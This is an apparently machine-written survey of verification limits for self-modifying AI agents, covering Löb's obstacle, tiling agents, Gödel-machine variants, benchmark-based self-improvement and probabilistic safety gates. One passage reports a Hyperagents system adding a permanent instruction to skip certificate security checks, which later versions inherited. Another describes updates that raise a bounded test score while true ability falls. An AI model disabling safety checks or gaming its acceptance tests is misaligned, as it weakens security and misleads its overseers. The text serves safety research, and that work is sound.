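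This guarantee requires extra time, because r can take about twice as many steps as the faster of its two parts. If the number does not exist, r runs forever on tasks 2 and 3, where p halts with a wrong answer. The construction also requires r to be able to check whether an answer is right, because otherwise r could not determine which program's answer to return.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that proof-carrying code must sacrifice one of three things: the freedom to make any modification, a limit on how long verification takes, or an exact guarantee. He argues the same of other methods, including filtering a system's actions, planning only a limited number of steps ahead, and isolating the system. An agent that requires proofs gives up some of its freedom, since it cannot adopt a good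 successor that has no proof.

### Restricted programming languages

Moser and colleagues also mention languages in which the effect of an update on the score is decidable. For example, a language could allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every program in such a language halts, so an agent can compare p and q on the four tasks by running both to the end. Unlike the bounded score, this comparison counts every success, however late it comes.

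The runs may be far too long, though. A short program can start with x = 1 and replace x with 2^x six times, computing each 2^x by starting from 1 and doubling x times. The last replacement alone takes 2^65,536 doublings.

The language also leaves out some useful programs that always halt, including its own interpreter. An interpreter takes the code of any program in the language and an input, and returns that program's output. If the language contained one, we could use it to write a program d that runs any given program on that program's own code and adds 1 to the output. Given its own code, d would have to output a number 1 greater than its own output, which is impossible. So an agent written in this language cannot run every possible successor in the language to the end. It has to use a step limit or rely on a program written in a stronger language to run the test.

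Some questions remain undecidable even in a language where every program halts. For example, a program could take a number x and output 0 if x is odd and equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and 1 otherwise. It always halts, but nobody knows whether it outputs 1 on every input. The argument used for agents with a limited budget also shows that no program can decide, for every program in the language, whether that program always outputs 1.

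An agent that needs to decide such questions must use a weaker language. If programs have no loops and can only add, subtract and compare whole numbers, claims about their outputs are statements of Presburger arithmetic, which is decidable. Gumbau gives another example, the theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication, which is decidable because it cannot define the whole numbers. Claims about a neural network can be stated in this theory if the network has no loops, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces negative results with 0, and we treat its numbers as exact.

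| Successors allowed | What an agent can always decide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of p with a different 20-bit table of constants, all of which halt | Which of the 1,048,576 versions completes the most tasks on a finite list | No other changes |
| Programs whose loops fix their number of repetitions in advance | Which of two programs completes more tasks on a finite list | Possibly enormous running times, and no interpreter for the language |
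| Programs without loops that add, subtract and compare whole numbers | Whether a program outputs 1 on every input | No searches, and no multiplication of one input by another |

### Designs that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar restriction for AI systems. It assumes that a computable "judge" can approve or reject each output, and calls a system aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Since no program can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned, the paper recommends building systems that are certain to halt.

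A feed-forward neural network always halts because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation. If its inputs have L bits, a program can test all 2^L of them, which makes alignment decidable. But with L = 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, testing every input at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

Loops can remove the guarantee. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent that repeatedly calls the model adds another loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They consider a limit such as 2^80 tractable, unlike 2^1,000,000, but 2^80 steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

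They also claim that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable. This is true if the system has finitely many possible inputs, as in their example with L bits, but not in general. For example, consider a program that outputs 0 if x is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and 1 otherwise. It always halts, but no one knows whether it ever outputs 0.

Melo and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation because it avoids testing every input. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with an approved one. The final output is therefore aligned by construction, whatever the network does. Like the program r, the method depends on recognising a good output, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The filter also does not ensure that the system is useful, since a system would pass even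 if all its outputs were replaced.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau replies that finite, halting machines do not solve the problem. He uses a theorem, proved by Boris Trakhtenbrot in 1950, that no machine can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A sentence of first-order logic is a claim about objects and the relations between them, expressed with words such as "not", "and", "for every" and "there is". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with such relations.

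To prove this, we write for each program a a sentence that describes a complete run of a on a Turing machine. The objects represent both moments and tape cells. The relations specify which object comes next, the machine's state at each moment, the position of the head and the symbol in each cell. The sentence says that the machine starts correctly, that every moment follows from the one before according to a's instructions, and that the machine eventually halts.

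If program a halts, a large enough finite structure can encode its run, so the sentence is true in that structure. If a never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when a never halts. A machine that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would let us list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

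For example, suppose that machine number n runs for n steps, searching for the odd number, and does something harmful if it finds it. We can show that machine 1,000 is harmless by running it for 1,000 steps. But showing that all the machines are harmless would require proving that the odd number does not exist.

Gumbau accepts that safety is decidable for any one finite structure, but argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite structure because it could turn into any of them. It could do so only if its hardware can grow without limit. An agent limited to a billion bits of memory has only finitely many possible successors, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to deciding which of them are safe.

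Even if the hardware can grow, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. For example, a program that immediately outputs 1 does so on a machine of any size, and this has a short proof. Gumbau's reply therefore refutes the idea that finiteness makes universal verification possible, but not the claim that a particular halting system can be verified.

### When a finite check takes too long

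Gumbau's other objection is that checking even one finite system may be impractical. The earlier method simulates a deterministic machine with M bits of memory and no new input for up to 2^M steps, which can take far too long. But it needs only slightly more than 2M bits of memory, M for a copy of the machine and M for a step counter. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong, at least about memory, to suggest that verifying a computer takes a much larger one.

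Gumbau argues that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. He concludes that some cases have no method faster than exponential time, assuming that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than PSPACE. That assumption rules out polynomial-time methods, but not methods with running times between polynomial and exponential.

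A hardness result of this kind describes how difficulty grows over an unlimited family of systems, so it does not show that any particular system is hard to verify. Gumbau's own example of a hard case is ordinary chess. A finite calculation would give the best move in any position, but chess has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to go through.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system can avoid both long proofs and exhaustive checks by measuring how well its successors perform. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. For example, a new tool may help a coding agent that uses one language model but confuse an agent that uses another. Their system therefore tests each new agent on programming tasks.

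Each agent consists of Python code that lets a language model read, write and run programs. The model itself stays the same, and the agent can change only the code around it, such as its tools and instructions. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has a chance.
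2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a change and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. More promising agents get further tests, on up to 60 and then 200 tasks in the main experiment.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Each experiment produced 80 new agents, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025.

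| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |

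The system does not require a new agent to be better than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have blocked this line of agents. A Gödel machine could accept a lower-scoring agent, but only with a proof that later gains would make up for the loss.

Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder.

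The rules for picking parents and maintaining the archive are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent that is good at programming tasks may still be bad at producing better agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Ideally, it would use the expected score of the clade's best agent when the search ends. It estimates this by the share of tests that the clade has passed so far.

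Suppose agent a passed 5 of 10 tests and its two descendants passed 2 and 3 of 10. Agent b passed 4 of 10, but its two descendants passed 6 and 8. The estimate is 10/30 (33%) for a and 18/30 (60%) for b, so the system is more likely to pick b as a parent, although a itself scored higher.

To test this idea, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared each method's estimates with the best scores that the agents' descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. Without the weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41.

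A system that knew the exact clade values could provably do what a Gödel machine would do, assuming that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, every modification uses the same amount of resources and searching for proofs uses none. The original Gödel machine has to account for the resources its search uses, and the real system has only estimates of the clade values. The result therefore explains the choice of measure but does not guarantee that the system's choices are optimal.

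In a direct comparison that started from an agent with a score of 40%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 of the 60 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% (32 tasks). The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours, less than half the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231.

A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used. It solved 83 of them (40.1%), compared with 34.8% for the first agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 82 with the same language model.

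### What a higher benchmark score establishes

Agents based on language models usually behave differently from one run to the next, so a score is only an estimate. If an agent has a 55% chance of solving each of 60 independent tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The two-task difference between the Huxley and Darwin machines is well within this range.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents also overstates the winner's ability, because some of its success may be luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used to choose it but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both. Testing on unused tasks reduces this problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain was 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search and 5.3 points on unused ones. The gain on unused tasks is evidence that the agent had improved at similar programming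 tasks.

Tests on unused tasks are less informative if the language model saw those tasks in training. Wang, Piękos and colleagues raise this concern about SWE-bench and also report a result on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite. Their agent, using a newer model, solved 27.0% of its tasks, while the previous leader solved 24.7%.

A higher score is weaker evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that a higher-scoring agent is also better at this, since modifying an agent is a programming task, but the low correlations in the Huxley-Gödel experiments are evidence against this assumption. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn that changes made only to raise a score could introduce security flaws or other unwanted behaviour. Since the search tries only a small number of programs, it gives no reason to think the best agent found is the best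 possible.

### Keeping the ability to generalise

An agent that modifies how it learns might fit its existing data better but lose the ability to generalise to new data. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition for avoiding this, based on the VC dimension of the family of prediction rules the agent can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which the family can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way.

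For example, a threshold rule answers "yes" to every number above some threshold and "no" to the rest. Such rules can give any single number either label, but none can answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, so their VC dimension is 1. Lookup tables of unlimited size can store any answers for any cases, so their VC dimension is infinite. A table's perfect match with past data is therefore no evidence that its answers to new cases are correct.

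If a family of rules has finite VC dimension, a fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly best rule in it, whatever process generates the examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the same finite limit applies to the VC dimension of every family it can reach.

Requiring proofs does not ensure this. In the paper's model, an agent makes a change only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility. If the utility rewards a better fit to past data and gives even a small bonus for a larger VC dimension, the agent can keep proving that it should expand its family of rules. A Gödel machine considers rewards over its whole lifetime, so this example does not show that it would make the same mistake.

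Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a "Two-Gate" rule to keep the agent within the limit. The agent chooses a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most K before it sees a separate set of n validation examples. It then accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

- The new prediction rule belongs to the chosen family.
- The error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ.

Here τ is the improvement that the agent wants to guarantee, and ε is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. The difference between two rules' validation errors is then within 2ε of the difference between their true errors, so the true error falls by at least τ. Because this bound holds for the whole family, the agent can use the same validation examples for any number of changes.

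Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). If K = 100, δ = 0.05 and the constant is 1, a million validation examples give an ε of about 0.01. To guarantee an improvement of 1 percentage point, the agent then needs the validation error to fall by about 3 points. With 10,000 examples, the error has to fall by about 21 points, so the rule rejects many real improvements. The number of changes is also limited. If the true error starts at 30% and no rule in the family does better than 10%, the agent can make at most 20 changes that each remove at least 1 point.

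In one experiment by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, an agent with capped capacity reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an uncapped agent. They acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise well despite high capacity, but argue that the risk builds up over many modifications. Their theorem shows only that an uncapped agent loses a guarantee that holds for every source of data. The agent may still learn well from the data it actually receives.

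The guarantee also requires that all examples come independently from the same unchanging source. An agent whose actions affect what it observes next generally does not meet this condition.

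## Keeping a guarantee over many generations

A guarantee for one rewrite may not hold for a series of them. An agent can pass its own test at every step and still get worse. An agent that accepts only proven improvements may be unable to approve a successor that follows the same rule. And if each check has a small chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows with each generation.

### Rising test scores and falling ability

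The bounded searcher accepts an update only if it raises the bounded score, the number of tasks a program completes within a time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of such updates that each lower the true score J, which has no time limit.

Suppose that there are six tasks and the limit is a million steps. The first program, p₀, idles for slightly more than a million steps on every task and then outputs 1. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

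| Program | Outputs 1 at once | Idles, then outputs 1 | Outputs 0 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | None | Tasks 0 to 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | Task 0 | Tasks 1 to 4 | Task 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | Tasks 0 and 1 | Tasks 2 and 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | Tasks 0 to 2 | None | Tasks 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 |

The gate's verdicts are correct, since the bounded score rises each time. It fails to detect the lost tasks because the earlier program did not complete them within a million steps either. Self-reference does not cause this failure, because none of these programs runs the gate or depends on its verdict.

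Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the limit fixed for routine checks and occasionally re-testing with a larger one. With a limit of two million steps, p₀ scores 6 and p₁ scores 5, so an agent that has kept p₀ can go back to it. A larger limit does not rule out the problem, since a similar series could idle for longer. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall if the process that proposes updates adapts to the re-test schedule.

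Something similar happens in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scores used to accept updates can rise while externally measured correctness falls. It also describes an experiment with Hyperagents, the system that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. Some training tasks used website certificates that a normal security check rejects, and the system added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

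### Successors that act on proofs

The true score cannot fall if every update comes with a proof, in a sound theory T, that it raises J. If p₁ is better than p₀ and p₂ is better than p₁, then p₂ is better than p₀, and the same reasoning extends to any number of updates.

This works as long as the same gate stays in place. But an agent that replaces all its code also replaces the gate, so its successor will decide which later rewrites to accept. The agent therefore has to judge what its successor will do when the successor relies on its own proofs.

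The agent could try to work out each of those decisions in advance, but it would then have to do its successor's work itself. For a long series of rewrites, it would have to analyse designs that nobody has thought of yet. A general argument would be much more useful: the successor acts only when it has proved that the action is good, and whatever it proves is true, so its actions are good. To use this argument, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which is difficult.

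### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory can confirm the reliability of its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", this is the second incompleteness theorem. The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, and T can prove it only if T also proves 0 = 1.

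Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add the axiom "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Hence "φ is false" contradicts the axioms of T, and T proves φ.

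### The obstacle for an identical copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, study agents that approve building very similar agents, which then approve the next ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem blocks the most straightforward design, a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for an agent that has a fallback action and a program that may suggest a different action, together with a proof in T that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise. If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback.

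Suppose such an agent is about to hand over control to an exact copy of itself. The copy has three options. It can do nothing, which is its fallback and earns 0 points, take action a, which earns 5, or take action b, which loses 10. T proves the value of each option. Before handing over control, the agent wants to prove that the copy will earn at least 0 points.

T can prove from the copy's code that if the copy takes action b, then it has a proof in T that b is at least as good as doing nothing. The agent then needs to prove that if such a proof exists, b is in fact at least as good as doing nothing. Since T already proves that b is worse than doing nothing, the agent would have to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so T would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

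More generally, suppose that T proved, for every action, "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is". By Löb's theorem, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst possible choice.

The agent lacks a proof that its own theory is consistent. Rice's theorem is not relevant here, because the agent has only one candidate, knows its code and needs no test for arbitrary programs.

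If the copy always halts within a known time, the agent can reach the same conclusion by simulating it, though the simulation takes at least as long as the copy does. The obstacle therefore blocks the general argument but doesn't rule out every proof that a copy is safe.

### Putting off a task forever

We can't avoid the obstacle by using a theory T with an axiom that everything T proves is true. Such a theory exists, but it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

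Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the bad decisions that can result with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, which is its fallback, or wait and keep its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed if it waits again. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

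An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also prevents a mistake, and any way around the obstacle must not reintroduce that mistake. Fallenstein and Soares report that two earlier attempts, including one that used probabilities instead of proofs, failed because of the paradox.

### Theories that weaken with each generation

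Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger theory can justify trusting a weaker one's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe a method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper that uses this fact. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be ZFC plus, for each statement, an axiom that the statement is true if ZFC proves it. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms for T₁, and so on.

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the previously missing claim as an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and it cannot justify an eighth in this way. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set.

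An agent could raise the limit from seven by starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but someone has to choose the number in advance, and every handover uses up a level, even if the successor is otherwise identical. Each successor can also prove less than the program it replaces. For example, an agent with T₇ can prove that a search for a contradiction in T₆ never ends, and can replace that search with "print 1". Its successor, which uses T₆, cannot prove that the search never ends.

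Fallenstein and Soares consider another approach more promising. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories S₀, S₁, S₂, … in which each theory proves that the next one is right about Π₁ statements (those of the form "for every t…"), such as "for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". An agent can therefore move to the next theory at each rewrite without ever running out.

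The theories still get weaker in one respect, because S₁ cannot prove that S₀ is consistent. If it did, S₀ could verify that S₁ has such a proof. Consistency is a statement of the right form, so S₀ would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only statements of this form. "Someone will press the button at some time" has a different form, "there is a t…", so an agent cannot use these theories to justify waiting as in the paradox. It also cannot use them to justify a successor on the grounds that the successor will eventually complete every task.

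Fallenstein and Soares show that the method can cover comparisons of total reward if later rewards count for less. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that each step counts half as much as the one before, so the total is at most 2. A rewrite earns 0.4 per step and the fallback earns 0.5. After four steps, the rewrite has earned 0.75 and can gain at most another 0.125, so its total cannot exceed 0.875. The fallback has already earned 0.9375, so four steps are enough to refute the claim that the rewrite is at least as good. Every false claim of this kind fails after finitely many steps, so we can state the claim as "for every number of steps, the calculation does not refute it". The rewards and weights must be rational and computable.

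### Gödel machines and probabilistic agents

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, as Steunebrink had suspected. The machine cannot use the general argument to approve another Gödel machine with the same theory.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a second difficulty. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged, the machine needs an upper bound on the value of continuing. But if its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove any target theorem and might happen to adopt the best possible rewrite. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its theory consistent, so they conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than continuing.

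This conclusion is too strong. In the earlier rewrite example, the new program contained no proof searcher, so the machine did not have to trust any later proofs. It only had to rule out another rewrite within 200 steps, which it could do with a finite calculation. The obstacle matters when the successor will keep searching for proofs and the machine cannot calculate what the successor will do.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means choosing the policy that looked best before any observations. Avoiding the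 obstacle is not enough by itself, because the procrastination paradox also arose in a system based on probabilities.

### Whether a property survives the next rewrite

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau considers a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. He calls a program safe if it has some chosen extensional property. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The theorem has three conditions:

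- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- A program that never halts is unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- Some safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these conditions, whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it computes. A program that never halts keeps its status, and at least one safe program does not. Keeping its status is therefore a nontrivial extensional property, so Rice's theorem applies. Gumbau describes the result as Rice's theorem applied one level up.

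He also concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe. This does not follow. In his example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the next version runs forever on every input except 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not remain safe" is correct. The theorem still holds for this rule only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe now.

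His conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on task 0. On task 0, the next version does whatever the current version does on task 1. On task 2, it outputs 1 more than the current version does, and on all other tasks it does the same as the current version. A safe program then remains safe only if it outputs 1 on task 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every safe program.

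Gumbau also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. The rule above gives a counterexample. If a program outputs 1, 1 and 0 on tasks 0, 1 and 2, the next version outputs 1, 1 and 1, the one after that outputs 1, 1 and 2, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof shows that every version is safe.

He also doubts that one AI system could supervise another. He argues that an adequate supervisor has to be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a proof-based gate can supervise a system far more general than itself, because it only has to check the proofs the system supplies.

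Gumbau also shows that if a tester checks only finitely many inputs of each version, some series of programs passes every test although every version is unsafe. For example, the tester might check version t on inputs 0 to t, while version t answers those correctly and all larger inputs wrongly. As with the falling true score, the failures always start just outside the tested range. The result assumes that the tester sees only outputs. A gate that also reads the code could find the instruction to give wrong answers.

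### Keeping the total risk finite

Most practical gates sometimes make mistakes, and even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over many updates. Suppose that every proposal is unsafe and that a gate accepts each one with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that it rejects every proposal is 37% over 1,000 proposals and less than 0.005% over 10,000. To keep the total risk low forever, the gate has to become stricter over time, but it may then reject almost every useful update too.

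Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can avoid both problems. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if the proposal is unsafe, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

- The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- The sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

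If the δₙ add up to 0.01, the probability of ever accepting an unsafe update is at most 1%. Scrivens says that any finite total makes the system "almost surely safe", but this is wrong. For example, if δₙ = 0.5/n², the total is about 0.82. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the gate has only a 36% chance of never accepting one.

The requirement on aₙ means that the expected number of accepted safe updates grows without limit if safe proposals keep coming, but the updates need not be improvements. An agent that switches forever between two equally good settings could meet the requirement.

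### When overlapping evidence stops progress

Scrivens's main theorem is about gates that see only some features of an update, such as a test score. Suppose that the gate sees one number, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 1 for safe updates and 0 for unsafe ones. The best gate accepts every update whose number is above some threshold:

| Threshold | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
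|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% |

A higher threshold lowers both rates towards zero. Scrivens proves that when the two distributions overlap in this way, aₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where the constants C and β depend on the distributions and β is less than 1. In the example, we can take β = 0.75 and C = 4.5. If the gate keeps δₙ at or below 1/n², then aₙ is at most 4.5/n^1.5. These values add up to less than 12, so the gate accepts fewer than 12 safe updates on average, however long the agent runs.

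The theorem covers every schedule in which δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, as long as the distributions are similar enough for that p. It does not cover slower schedules such as δₙ = 1/(n × (ln n)²), which also has a finite total. Scrivens acknowledges that on such a schedule, a gate of this kind might meet both requirements, finite total risk and endless updates. With the normal distributions above, the best gate does meet both, because the ratio of aₙ to δₙ eventually grows faster than (ln n)².

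Progress would still be very slow. For a fixed number of proposals, the best gate spreads its total risk equally over them. In the example with a total risk of 1, it accepts on average at most 33 safe updates out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million. With a total risk of 0.01, it accepts about 2 out of a million.

### Checking the whole update

Scrivens contrasts these gates with one that verifies updates and never accepts an unsafe one. Suppose someone has verified that a robot's controller keeps it at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle in a fixed set of situations. Suppose also that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most 10 × d metres. Every controller within 0.05 of the original is then safe in those situations. A gate that accepts exactly these controllers has δₙ = 0. If the proposals keep coming from the same distribution around the original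 controller, aₙ stays constant and above zero, so the gate meets both requirements.

All the accepted controllers lie within 0.05 of the original, however many times the agent changes. Before it can go further, someone has to verify a new controller and measure its distance from obstacles again. Scrivens attributes this gate's advantage to verification, but the gate also has more information, because it uses all the parameters instead of a few features. A classifier with the same information could accept exactly the same controllers.

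Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 parameters that had been added to it. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it. Scrivens used random samples to estimate how sensitive the model is to changes, then multiplied the estimate by 5. The guarantee depends on the result being at least as high as the model's true sensitivity.

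A gate can also do better by collecting more evidence about later updates. Scrivens's theorem assumes that the distributions stay the same, but averaging several independent measurements of each update separates safe updates from unsafe ones more clearly. In the example with normal distributions, suppose the gate must accept half of all safe updates and keep δₙ at 0.006/n², for a total risk below 1%. It needs 7 measurements for the first update, 33 for the thousandth and 60 for the millionth. Repeating the tests will not help, however, if an unsafe update behaves exactly like a safe one in every test the gate can run.
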